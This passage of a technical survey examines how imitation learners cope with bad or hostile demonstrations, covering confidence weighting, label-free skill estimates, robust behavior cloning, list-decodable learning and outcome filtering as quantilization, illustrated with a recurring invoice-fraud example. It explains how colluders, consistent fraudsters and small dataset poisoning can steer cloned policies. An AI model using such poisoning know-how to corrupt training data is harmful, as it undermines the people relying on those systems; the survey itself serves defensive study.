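Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the idea of weighting and aims to make the weights easier to obtain or more reliable. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adapts Xu and colleagues' method to also use known bad demonstrations, by training a second discriminator on them and subtracting its output from the first's. A company could train the second discriminator on records of fraud it has already caught, although the discriminator may not detect a new scheme.

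*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) keeps the discriminator but uses the weight d/(1 − d). This weight is 9 at d = 0.9 and 99 at d = 0.99, and it has no upper limit, so a small error in d near 1 can multiply a pair's influence many times over. Yoon and Seo found that discriminators are unstable early in training and when expert data is scarce, so they add a term that pulls d toward a separate estimate of the correct value.

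Other methods try to do without labels. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) replaces graded scores with a decision to keep or drop each part of a demonstration, assuming that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) gives less weight to demonstrations that the robot physically cannot copy, without using confidence labels.

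Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, stay closest to Wu and colleagues' method, keeping the mixture and the Bayes formula but giving each demonstrator a separate α. They learn the confidence scores mainly from which demonstrator recorded each pair, and they need an expert to check only one to five pairs.

Their results show that trusting bad pairs can sharply lower the return. In one Ant experiment, only 10% of the pairs were good. The method uses its highest-scoring pairs as examples of good behavior, and the average return was 5,932 when it selected the top 10%, 3,663 at 15% and 1,757 at 20%. Selecting only the top 5% gave 5,888, almost as much as the top 10%. A designer who isn't sure how much of the data is good should therefore guess low, at least when the scores are accurate. Guessing low is riskier when fraud has the highest scores, as is using a small q.

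Pan and colleagues also replace the weights with a reward. The learner's reward for a pair with score f is −log(1 − f), which is about 2.3 at f = 0.9 and 6.9 at f = 0.999. They warn that a learner can get more reward by concentrating on a few high-scoring pairs than by behaving like the good demonstrators, and their proof that the learner recovers the optimal policy assumes it doesn't do this. Weighting by r/α never encourages such concentration because it trains the learner to match each pair's share of good behavior, so weights are the safer way to use the same scores for a base policy.

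## Can skill be estimated without any quality labels?

Confidence weighting needs someone to score, rank or vet at least a few demonstrations. Often nobody has done this, and a careful fraudster can fool the people who do. Several methods instead try to estimate skill from only the recordings and a note of who made each one, which a designer usually has. These methods can only compare demonstrations with one another, so they all rely on an assumption about how good behavior appears in the data, usually that it is the most common or the most consistent kind.

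### Accuracy from agreement

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on a simpler version of this problem. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene estimated how often people mislabel items when nobody knows the right labels. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each person's error rate by comparing their answers with the guess, then revises the guess by giving more weight to people with low error rates. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

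A case with three people shows why this can work. Suppose three clerks independently judge whether each of many bills is valid, and clerk i is right with probability p_i. Write e_i = 2p_i − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two clerks agree when both are right or both are wrong, which works out to

2 × (agreement rate of i and j) − 1 = e_i e_j.

With three clerks, there are three equations in three unknowns. If clerks 1 and 2 agree on 74% of bills, clerks 1 and 3 on 66%, and clerks 2 and 3 on 62%, then e_1e_2 = 0.48, e_1e_3 = 0.32 and e_2e_3 = 0.24. So e_1² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, which makes e_1 0.8 and means clerk 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for clerk 2 and 70% for clerk 3. All three estimates are made without knowing the correct answer for any bill.

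The equations have a second solution, in which the clerks are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. People who are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question also agree with each other, so both solutions give the same agreement rates. We can rule out the second one only by assuming that people are mostly right.

The calculation also requires the clerks' errors to be independent. Suppose clerks 1 and 2 are running a fraud together and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Clerk 3 is honest, works alone and is right 90% of the time. The two colluders agree on every bill, and each agrees with clerk 3 on 66% of bills. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for the colluders and 66% for clerk 3. Collecting more bills would reduce the random error in these estimates but would not correct them.

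Agreement is evidence of skill because people who work independently seldom make the same mistake, so their shared answers are usually correct. But people can also agree because they colluded or learned from the same flawed manual. Checking a few disputed bills would expose the colluders. When they disagree with clerk 3, clerk 3 is right 79% of the time, so a designer who checked 20 of these bills would expect to find clerk 3 right on about 16.

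### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Demonstrations are harder to compare than labels. Beliaev and colleagues point out that two demonstrators may never visit the same state, and that a state may have more than one good action. Their method, ILEED, replaces the unknown true label with an unknown good policy π. It gives each demonstrator i an expertise ρ_i(s) between 0 and 1 in each state s, and models that person's behavior as

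π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/|A|,

where |A| is the number of available actions. Someone with expertise 1 follows π exactly, and someone with expertise 0 picks at random. For continuous actions, such as robot movements, low expertise widens the spread around the good action instead.

ILEED computes expertise from two short lists of numbers, one for the skills the state requires and one for the skills the demonstrator has. Training adjusts π and both lists together to make the recordings as likely as possible. If every expertise is 1, this is ordinary cloning. Otherwise, the method can explain erratic actions by lowering the demonstrator's expertise, so π doesn't have to reproduce them.

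Beliaev and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent has to avoid obstacles. One of the ten demonstrators almost always followed a trained policy, and the other nine acted almost at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, close to the trained policy's 0.95, while cloning earned 0.18. Good demonstrators therefore don't have to be a majority. One was enough here because the other nine didn't consistently choose the same actions.

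ILEED can also combine demonstrators with different strengths. In another experiment, the agent had to complete three tasks in a row, and each of three demonstrators was expert at one task and nearly random at the others. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for cloning. This was the only experiment in which letting expertise vary by state helped.

ILEED's gains were smaller with real people. On the Square robot task with its six operators, ILEED averaged 66.4% success over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for a cloned policy with memory. With all six operators' data, ILEED did no better than the cloned policy. ILEED ordered five groups of online chess players correctly by rating, but its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest.

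Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the good policy, but only under conditions that include bad demonstrations fitting the model, and the model treats everything bad as random noise. Fraud is not random. Suppose a clerk can respond to a bill with no matching order in ten ways, one of which is to approve it. Honest clerks choose evenly among the nine cautious responses, a fraudster always approves, and everyone handles the same number of these bills. For this state, ILEED has two possible explanations:

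- The cautious responses are the good policy, and the fraudster is acting at random. The loss is ln 9 for each honest decision and ln 10 for each fraudulent one.
- Approving is the good policy, and the honest clerks are acting at random. The loss is ln 10 for each honest decision and zero for each fraudulent one.

The second explanation has the lower total loss unless honest clerks outnumber the fraudster by at least 22 to 1. With 21 honest clerks, ILEED would learn to approve every such bill, while a plain clone would approve about one in 22. If the honest clerks had all rejected these bills, four would have been enough for ILEED to treat the fraudster's approvals as noise. A strict shared procedure therefore protects the data better than individual good judgment does.

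The calculation assumes that expertise varies by state. If each person has a single expertise value, the fraudster's value stays high because of their competent work on other bills, and everyone else's is high too. ILEED would then copy the fraud at about the same rate as behavioral cloning.

### Weighting a clone by its own probabilities

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, do without even the demonstrators' names. They train an ordinary clone, then train a new one with each recorded action weighted by the probability that the old clone gave it. The new policy π maximizes the average of

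π_old(a | s) log π(a | s)

over the recordings, and the process repeats for five rounds. In each round they split the data into five parts, train a policy on each part, and average the five policies.

If a share p(a) of the recordings in a given state take action a, the first clone gives that action probability p(a). The second clone weights it by p(a) again, so its probability is proportional to p(a)², and after n rounds it is proportional to p(a)^n. Five rounds therefore have the same effect as sampling from the first clone at a temperature of 1/5.

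The table applies this to three situations in the invoice office, each with two possible actions, assuming every clone fits its data perfectly.

| Behavior | Round 1 (plain clone) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a bill with no order, as in two thirds of the recordings | 67% | 80% | 89% | 97% |
| Paying a duplicate bill, as six in ten clerks do | 60% | 69% | 77% | 88% |
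| Catching a forgery that one clerk in ten notices | 10% | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.002% |

The weights push the policy toward the most common action in each state. This is similar to always taking the most likely action, but more gradual. As a result, a rare expert's work has almost no influence on the policy.

Sharpening can make an action dominate even if it appears in only a minority of recordings. Suppose 10% of the recordings in some state show the same fraudulent step, and the other 90% are honest and spread evenly over 30 different responses. After five rounds of sharpening, the fraudulent step has a probability of 93%. Sharpening can multiply the probability of the most common action by up to one over its original share, which is a factor of ten here. The quantilizer can multiply it by up to a further 1/q.

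Sasaki and Yamashina's experiments favored their method because the bad actions were mostly scattered. In one comparison, random actions replaced the expert's at rates from 5% to 100%, averaging slightly more than half of all actions. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, their method scored between 1.00 and 1.09 on three simulated robots. That was competitive with 2IWIL, which used confidence labels and interaction with the environment. Plain GAIL, which imitates all demonstrators equally, scored at most 0.11.

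Much of the improvement came from averaging several policies. In a separate test on four robots, a single clone had a mean score of 0.196, a plain average of five clones 0.438, and the full method 0.747. Results were worse when the bad demonstrator always applied no force. Sasaki and Yamashina attribute this to the most common action shifting toward the bad one, and they list it as a limitation.

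Wang, Du and Xu (2023) tested the limitation in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* by mixing demonstrations from an optimal policy for a simulated four-legged robot with demonstrations from three weaker ones. They varied the optimal share from 50% down to about 17%. At 50%, Sasaki and Yamashina's method clearly beat ordinary cloning, which doesn't weight the data. Its advantage shrank as the share fell, and below 25% it did worse than cloning. Wang and colleagues explain that when suboptimal demonstrations dominate, the method's confidence scores shift to favor them.

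Wang and colleagues' own method, UID, assumes instead that demonstrations resembling the learner's clumsy early behavior are probably bad, and it steers the learner toward the others. On a nut-fitting task with ten human demonstrations, only three of them optimal, UID did better than the four methods they compared it with. But the assumption helps only against bad demonstrations that look like a beginner's, which a skilled malicious demonstrator's do not. They also prove that training settles only when the learner matches the whole mixture of good and bad demonstrations, so any protection comes from the order in which it learns.

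D-REX, another label-free method, makes its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy's actions and assuming that noisier behavior is worse. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the ranking-based method CAIL, argue that this assumption may not hold for random or malicious demonstrations. For example, adding noise to a policy that commits fraud would often make the fraud fail, so D-REX would rank the original fraud above the noisy version.

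### A loss that cancels minority errors

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) relies more explicitly on a majority. Its method, RIL-Co, trains a classifier to separate good behavior from bad without human labels, and the learner is trained to produce behavior that the classifier labels good. Many of the classifier's training labels are therefore wrong, and RIL-Co limits the damage with a symmetric loss, in which the penalties for calling an example good and for calling it bad always add up to a constant c.

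Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, and let L be the classifier's average loss on correct labels. Its average loss on the labels it actually receives is

(1 − η)L + η(c − L) = (1 − 2η)L + ηc.

If η is below one half, lowering this loss also lowers L, so the wrong labels don't change which classifier is best. They only weaken the signal, to a fifth of its strength at η = 0.4. If η is above one half, training favors the classifier that is most wrong. With an ordinary loss, wrong labels can change which classifier is best even when η is below one half, because the penalty for a confident mistake can grow without limit and a few bad labels can outweigh many good ones.

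RIL-Co gets its provisional labels from two classifiers, each trained on half of the demonstrations and labeling data for the other. This makes it harder for either classifier to reinforce its own early mistakes. The method assumes that more than half of the data comes from experts, and its experiments included up to 40% bad data. VILD, an earlier method that treats people whose actions vary little as more skilled, failed in the same experiments.

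The majority assumption fails for some of the invoice records, even though 90% of the episodes are competent. A flexible classifier can treat each kind of state separately, so the assumption has to hold in each one. Two thirds of the decisions on bills with no matching order are fraudulent, so the classifier would learn to classify approving those bills as good.

### Scoring robot demonstrations without outcomes

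Robotics researchers have recently turned to scoring whole demonstrations and training only on the best. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score them by how much the states reveal about the actions. The mutual information between states S and actions A is

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. It is high when a dataset contains many different actions but each state largely determines which one comes next. Such data is easier to clone. The first term is there because a robot that always did the same thing would otherwise get a perfect score.

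Hejna and colleagues' method, DemInf, compresses states and actions into short lists of numbers and estimates each state-action pair's contribution from how close its neighbors are. A demonstration's score is the average over its pairs. They don't filter individual pairs, because the moments that are hardest to predict, such as when to close the gripper, are often essential to the task.

Training on the demonstrations that DemInf selected improved success by 5 to 10% on simulated tasks. On Square, DemInf was the only score tested whose selected demonstrations gave better results than the full dataset. The researchers also collected demonstrations on a real robot arm, with the operator deliberately making mistakes half the time, such as dropping an object or moving jerkily. Training on the half that DemInf scored highest always beat training on a random half, but in the harder of the two tasks,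 training on all the demonstrations was slightly better still.

Hejna and colleagues assume that every demonstration succeeds at the task. They also warn that DemInf can give high scores to long pauses, which are very predictable. Predictable fraud may benefit in the same way, although not always. In an exact version of the score, a state-action pair contributes ln(P(a | s)/P(a)). Suppose clerks approve 95% of all bills but only 67% of those with no matching order. For a bill with no matching order, a fraudulent approval contributes ln(0.67/0.95), or about −0.35, and an honest rejection contributes ln(0.33/0.05), or about 1.9, so the honest action scores higher. But suppose that in a state that nobody else reaches, a fraudster always enters a payment code that makes up 0.1% of all actions. That step contributes ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is much higher than the score for the honest rejection.

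*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on successful demonstrations, without labels, to estimate how far each moment moves the task forward or back. In 512 simulated scenes, a policy trained on the data this model selected handled 290 bottles an hour, compared with 271 for DemInf and 237 for cloning all the data. Each selection method kept 31.5% of the data, so each could multiply a demonstration's share by up to 3.2. The model would presumably also give high progress scores to a fraudster who steadily closes invoices.

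Some scores don't measure what their designers intended. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* proposes judging a movement's smoothness by its power spectral density, which is the energy at each frequency of the motion. Xu and colleagues show that the sum of this energy over all frequencies depends only on the episode's length and the robot's positions. Shuffling the positions into a random order wouldn't change the sum, so it can't detect jerkiness. On Square, the score ranked demonstrations almost exactly by length, and keeping the best-scoring half selected the same 150 demonstrations as keeping the shortest half. On the invoice records, it would favor the fraud, as ranking by speed does. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, a 2026 comparison, also finds that scores based only on actions miss the structural defects that make policies worse.

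Choosing short demonstrations helped somewhat in Xu and colleagues' tests. On the Square task, it raised success from 70.7% with a random half of the data to 76.5%, which was still no better than training on all the data. Scores that favored unusual demonstrations did much worse. On the easier Can task, training on the quarter that one such score ranked highest gave 74.0% success, compared with 94.7% for a random quarter.

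So label-free scores don't reliably identify rare experts. A score that favors common behavior discards them, and one that favors unusual behavior groups them with the clumsiest demonstrators. ILEED can find a lone expert if everyone else errs at random, but if nine of ten clerks share a bad habit, it will rate the tenth, who doesn't have it, as the unskilled one.

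## What can robust statistics guarantee when some demonstrations are hostile?

A consistent, competent fraudster can violate the assumptions behind label-free estimates of skill. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some data is bad, makes the weaker assumption that the bad data can be anything but its share ε is limited.

### What the adversary can change

In the classic model, which carries the name of the statistician Peter Huber, the recordings come from a mixture

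P = (1 − ε)X + εN,

where X is honest behavior and N is anything the adversary chooses. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that this adversary can only add data, and has to do so without seeing the honest recordings. A clerk who commits fraud while the company records everyone's work fits this model well.

Diakonikolas and Kane mostly use a stronger model, in which the adversary inspects all the recordings and then replaces any fraction ε of them. This fits someone who can edit the archive. The difference between adding and replacing recordings matters most in rare situations. For example, only 50 honest episodes in the invoice records contain a bill with no matching order. A clerk who can only add recordings cannot remove those 50 rejections, but someone who can rewrite 0.5% of the archive can replace them all with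 approvals, leaving no recording in which such a bill is rejected.

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies the stronger model to imitation. The adversary can rewrite a fraction ε of the state-action pairs, for any ε below one half. Because ε is a fraction of pairs, not episodes, an adversary with ε = 1% can change one step in every 100-step episode.

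### Why a few forged recordings can mislead cloning

With unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy, plain cloning is fairly robust. An adversary who rewrites a fraction ε of the situation-action pairs can't change any frequency in the data by more than ε. So the clone's total variation distance from honest people's behavior is at most 2ε, averaged over the situations they face.

Because real models can't represent every policy, a few forged recordings can do much more damage to them. The cloning loss has no upper limit, so a single forged recording of an action that the honest policy never takes gives that policy an infinite loss. Training will then produce a different policy, even if it is wrong almost everywhere else.

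The median-of-means estimator limits the influence of hostile data. Suppose eight clerks report how many minutes a bill takes them (10, 12, 11, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 10), and a ninth, who wants to distort the figure, reports 900. The average is about 109. If we split the nine numbers, in this order, into three batches of three, the batch averages are 11, 10 and about 307. Their median is 11, because the false report affects only its own batch.

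If a share ε of the values is bad, at most a share εb of the batches contains a bad value, where b is the batch size. Keeping b at or below 1/(3ε) leaves at least two thirds of the batches clean. The largest allowed batch size is 33 when 1% of the data is bad, 3 when 10% is bad, and 1 when 20% is bad. Larger batches are better within this limit, because the median of single values can be far from the average if the values are skewed.

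### Robust Behavior Cloning

Liu and colleagues replace the average loss in cloning with a median of batch losses. Their method, Robust Behavior Cloning, trains a policy π against a rival policy π′ and looks for

min over π, max over π′, of median_j [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)],

where ℓ_j(π) is π's average cloning loss on batch j. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Shuffle the state-action pairs into batches of size at most 1/(3ε).
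2. Compute how much worse π does than π′ on each batch.
3. Pick the batch with the median difference.
4. On that batch, adjust π to shrink the difference and π′ to widen it.

The expert's own policy is one of the rivals, so a policy that no rival can beat on the median batch must predict that batch about as well as the expert's policy does.

Liu and colleagues tested Robust Behavior Cloning on four simulated robots, with 60,000 state-action pairs for each. They corrupted up to 20% of the pairs, chosen at random, by either pushing the recorded actions to their extreme values or replacing them with random ones. Robust Behavior Cloning did nearly as well as plain cloning did on clean data, while plain cloning on the corrupted data failed badly. In a test with 15% corruption, plain cloning still failed when the dataset grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. The robust method also beat Sasaki and Yamashina's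 method of reweighting a clone by its own probabilities. The robust method took roughly two to four times as long to reach 95% of expert performance as plain cloning did on clean data.

These are good results against random corruption. But a hostile demonstrator would choose which states to corrupt, and we have to rely on the theorem for that case.

### Reading the guarantee closely

The theorem bounds the squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Up to constants, the bound is

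log|Π|/N + τ,

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration and N is the number of pairs. The first term shrinks as data accumulates. The second, τ, is the final value of the training objective. Liu and colleagues say that part of it scales with 1/b, which is of order ε, and that the rest comes from imperfect optimization. More data reduces neither part.

Because the bound is on the squared distance, the distance itself can be of order √ε. If the constants are about 1, then 1% corruption allows a distance of 0.1 and 10% corruption allows 0.32. This guarantee is weaker than the 2ε that plain cloning gives under ideal conditions, so the theorem is useful mainly when the model is too limited for those conditions to hold. A companion theorem bounds lost reward by multiplying √ε by the square of the task's effective length. For a task of about 100 steps with 1% corruption, that bound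 is 1,000, which is ten times the most reward anyone could earn.

The theorem is stated for any ε below one half, but the rule b ≤ 1/(3ε) can't be satisfied when ε is above one third, because a batch must contain at least one pair. When ε is between one sixth and one third, as in the 20% experiments, every batch has exactly one pair. Then 1/b is 1, and a bound of order 1 is uninformative because a squared total variation distance can't exceed 1.

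Single-pair batches also change what the method learns. Suppose honest clerks follow one acceptable procedure 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. The median pair shows the common procedure, so the winning policy always follows it. Even with no corrupted data, this policy achieves the best possible objective, zero, while its distance from the clerks is 0.3. Liu and colleagues suggest using a small final objective to certify the result, but here it would certify a policy that copies the clerks badly. The problem probably didn't show up in their experiments because a simulated expert, unlike a group of people, has roughly one right action in each state.

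A designer can keep the batches larger by assuming a low ε, but that is risky too. If the designer assumes 1% corruption and uses batches of 33, but the true rate is 10%, only about 3% of batches would be clean.

Rare situations are a separate weakness. If each invoice episode counts as one decision and ε is set to 1%, for the fraud alone, the 10,000 decisions make about 303 batches. The 150 decisions about unmatched bills can appear in at most 150 of them. A policy that approves every unmatched bill therefore ties with an otherwise identical policy that rejects them all on more than half of the batches, and the median difference is exactly zero. The objective gives the designer almost no reason to prefer the honest policy.

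### The error that more data can't remove

Better algorithms could improve on √ε, but some error of order ε will always remain. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this limit by constructing two different honest distributions that produce identical data once each is mixed with its own hostile data.

Suppose 10% of the demonstrators are hostile, and 10% of the recordings show a clerk splitting a large bill into two payments. It could be that hostile clerks always do this and honest ones never do, or that hostile clerks never do it and honest ones do it 11.1% of the time. The recordings look the same either way, however many there are, so any estimate of the honest rate is off by at least 5.5 percentage points in one of the two cases.

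A quantilizer can turn a distance of δ into a δ/q share of bad output. At q = 0.1 and with 1% hostile data (ε = 0.01), a distance of ε therefore allows 10% of the output to be bad, and a distance of √ε allows all of it.

The size of the unavoidable error also depends on what the designer can assume about honest data. For estimating an average with ε = 1%, Diakonikolas and Kane's results give errors of roughly 0.01 standard deviations if honest data follows a bell curve, 0.02 if the designer knows only that extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve, and 0.1 if the designer knows only that the variance is limited. An adversary can add or delete extreme values, which is harder to notice when the designer knows less about the extremes in honest data.

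When each recording consists of many measurements, hostile recordings can shift the average a lot without any one of them looking strange. Taking the median of each measurement separately can give an error that grows with the square root of the number of measurements. Algorithms from 2016 onward avoid that growth, often by checking the variance in every direction. For example, 1% of the data can shift an average by 0.1 standard deviations only if it lies about 10 standard deviations away, which doubles the variance in that direction. The algorithm can then find that direction and remove the recordings responsible.

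Robust statistics don't filter out hostile recordings that cause only a small shift. This is acceptable when the designer wants an average, but in a base policy a small shift can be a 1% chance of fraud.

Reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, where the recordings include rewards, has similar results for tasks with many steps. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves, for a simple class of environments, that the loss of reward is at least roughly the total amount of corruption divided by the number of episodes. This minimum is higher when the data covers the environment poorly. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates a guaranteed minimum return for agents trained on data of which an adversary has altered 10% or 20%, and its agents did much better than that minimum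 under actual attacks. But a return is also an average, so an agent could keep a high return while committing fraud in one episode out of a hundred.

### When honest demonstrators also slip

The discussion so far has assumed that the honest recordings are entirely good. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who follows a good policy at each step with probability 1 − η and otherwise acts on noise, and asks how much data a learner needs to match the good policy without the noise. For a task with H steps, the noise can multiply the data needed to learn from fixed recordings by roughly (1 − η)^−H. With 100 steps, that is about 2.7 times as much data at η = 1% and about 38,000 times as much at η = 10%, even if the designer knows exactly how the noise works. This happens because a slip takes the recording somewhere the good policy might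 never go, and few long recordings are free of slips.

The learner no longer needs exponentially much data if it acts for itself and asks the demonstrator what to do in each state it reaches. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a task of adding 31 numbers modulo 7, one step at a time. The demonstrator erred at 20% of the steps and produced random output after its first mistake. Cloning had learned nothing after more than a million interactions, while their version of the interactive method reached perfect accuracy. The interactive method does little good, however, if the demonstrator answering the questions is malicious.

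When the designer doesn't know how the noise works, it may be impossible to work out the good policy. Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume that the good policy always takes the same action in a given state, and that no single action makes up more than a share ρ of the noise. If η is the share of steps that are noisy, their method works when η(1 + ρ) < 1, because the good action is then more common than any wrong one. If errors are spread thinly, with ρ = 0.01, the method tolerates noise at up to 99% of steps. If hostile demonstrators always choose the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the method works only when fewer than half of the steps are noisy.

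### When half or more of the data is hostile

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why no method can guarantee a single correct answer when half the data is hostile. Suppose 5,000 recordings show clerks who reject bills with no matching order, and 5,000 show clerks who pay such bills. The recordings would be the same whichever group was hostile, so any method that returns a single answer will be wrong in one of the two cases.

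A method can still return a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is accurate, an approach called list-decodable learning. If only a quarter of the recordings are honest, hostile people can create three other groups that are just as large and consistent, so the list needs at least four entries. The list can stay fairly short because hostile data that resembles honest data can't move an answer far, and hostile data that would move it far forms a separate cluster.

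Charikar and colleagues propose using a small set of verified recordings to choose from the list. About log(m) recordings should be enough to pick from m candidates, if the candidates differ often enough for the differences to show up in a few recordings. Policies that differ only on rare bills don't meet this condition. Only about 0.5% of honest invoice episodes involve a bill with no matching order, so 20 randomly chosen honest episodes have about a 10% chance of including one. The designer would do better to find cases where the candidates disagree and have someone check those.

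Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, calculate the cost of a more accurate list. They study averages of bell-curve data when a share α is honest. To get one candidate within t standard deviations of the truth, the list needs about

L = exp(log²(1/α)/t²)

entries, up to a constant in the exponent, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. Choosing from the list takes about log(L)/t² verified points. If α is a quarter and the constants are 1, an error of 0.5 takes about 2,200 candidates and 31 verified points. An error of 0.1 takes more than 10^83 candidates and about 19,000 verified points. Averaging the verified points directly would take about 1/t² points per measurement, so at t = 0.1 the untrusted data saves effort only if each recording has more than about 190 measurements.

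*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner with some verified data can still learn simple threshold rules when most of the crowd workers labeling its data are adversarial.

Verified data can be very effective when there are only two candidates to choose between. Pan and colleagues found that their model could learn its confidence scores backwards, rating good pairs as bad and bad pairs as good, so they have an expert check a few pairs. If most of the checked labels are wrong, the method flips all the labels. In their hardest robot task, about 14% of the labels were wrong even when the scores were not reversed. A single random check would then cause a mistaken flip 14% of the time, and a majority of five checks about 2% of the time. But their bad demonstrators were unskilled rather than hostile. An expert who mistakes a forged invoice for a real one could flip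 the scores in a fraudster's favor.

### Cloning with a clean reference set

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use a verified reference set to weight every recording, much as Xu and colleagues do with their discriminator. But Pandian and Baheri's discriminator judges whole episodes, and they don't train the policy on the reference set. Each episode's weight is d/(1 − d), clipped to between 0.001 and 2, where d is the discriminator's score for how much the episode resembles the reference set.

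They tested the weighted clone on four simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control tasks, with 20% to 100% of the episodes corrupted. The reference set was 20% of the expert episodes. The weighted clone kept more than 80% of its clean-data performance at contamination rates up to 60%, while plain cloning lost performance roughly in proportion to the corruption. The other baselines, the offline reinforcement learning methods BCQ and BRAC, broke down at lower rates. The weighted clone beat the best baseline in 93% of the comparisons.

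Pandian and Baheri didn't test an important alternative, which is simply to clone the clean reference set. When Xu and colleagues compared this with their own method, weighting the larger dataset did much better, but their expert set had only 10 episodes. The results at 100% contamination are also puzzling. Every training episode had noisy actions, so there were no clean episodes to find, yet the weighted clone scored more than 10,000 on the running robot, compared with about 2,500 for plain cloning.

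The theoretical guarantee that the error doesn't depend on the contamination rate ε holds only if the weight limit is at least 1/(1 − ε). The method's limit of 2 satisfies this up to 50% contamination. The method may still work beyond that, because cutting every clean episode's weight to 2 doesn't change their weights relative to one another. Raising the limit to 5, to cover 80% contamination, would quadruple the effect of discriminator mistakes on the bound. The bound measures those mistakes by their average over all episodes, which would rise by at most 0.01 even if the discriminator completely misjudged all 100 fraudulent invoice episodes.

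None of their corruptions resembles what a careful adversary would do. They added random noise to states or actions, shuffled later states, or flipped the sign of positive rewards, which cloning doesn't use. The action noise was very large, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range, so those episodes should be easy to distinguish from clean ones. A fraudster would try to make every recording look like the reference set, and if the discriminator couldn't separate the two, the fraudulent recordings would keep their 1% share.

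Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, carefully altered about 2.3% of a driving dataset and gained almost complete control over the cloned policy, while its ordinary driving stayed near baseline. Pandian and Baheri didn't test their discriminator on data poisoned this way.

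## Is choosing demonstrations by their results a form of optimization?

Comparing demonstrations with a verified reference set takes expert time. Outcome filtering is a quicker way to clean a dataset. It keeps the demonstrations that ended with a good proxy score and drops the rest, so it needs only one number per episode. A company might keep its fastest invoice episodes, and a robotics lab might keep the attempts that succeeded. But this is selection by score, and it amplifies bad behavior just as a quantilizer does.

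### Why a filter is a quantilizer

Let D(e) be the share of the recordings that show episode e. If a designer keeps only the top fraction f of recordings by proxy score, each episode e above the cut makes up D(e)/f of the remaining data. A perfect clone of that data therefore produces e with probability D(e)/f and never produces an episode below the cut.

Keeping the top fraction f of demonstrations, ranked by their results, is quantilization with q = f, whether the selection happens before or after training. The filter can multiply the probability of any episode, and the expected hidden cost, by at most 1/f.

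As with confidence weights, the limit doesn't cover the probability of an action within one state. A filter for speed can raise that probability much further by dropping every slow, careful response to an odd bill.

To build the quantilizers for the three games with misleading rewards, Carey ranked recorded games by the explicit reward, kept the top fraction q, and cloned the play in those recordings.

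| Game | Recorded episodes | Explicit reward | True reward | What a maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers | Trapped the ball |

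Carey's text gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds each. The only clear improvement over plain imitation was in Hopper at q = 0.01. Larger values of q did not improve much on imitation there.

The theory would have predicted that Video Pinball would win, because it is the only one of the three games in which the hidden part of the reward can't be positive, as the quantilizer's guarantee requires. The amount of data may explain why it didn't win. At q = 0.01, the filter leaves about 38 episodes of Hopper, nine of Mountain Car and four of Video Pinball, and a clone can't learn much from four episodes. Hopper's explicit reward was also a decent guide, since people who leaned forward more tended to get higher true scores.

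### Filters and quantilizers multiply

If a designer filters the recordings and later quantilizes the clone, the limits multiply. Write P for the clone of the filtered data and Q for the quantilizer built on it. Then

Q(e) ≤ P(e)/q ≤ D(e)/(f·q).

Suppose the company keeps the fastest 20% of its 10,000 invoice episodes. The 2,000 it keeps include all 100 fraudulent ones, so the fraud rate rises from 1% to 5%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then picks from the fastest tenth of what the clone does, and half of that is fraud, so the two steps together have multiplied the fraud rate by 50.

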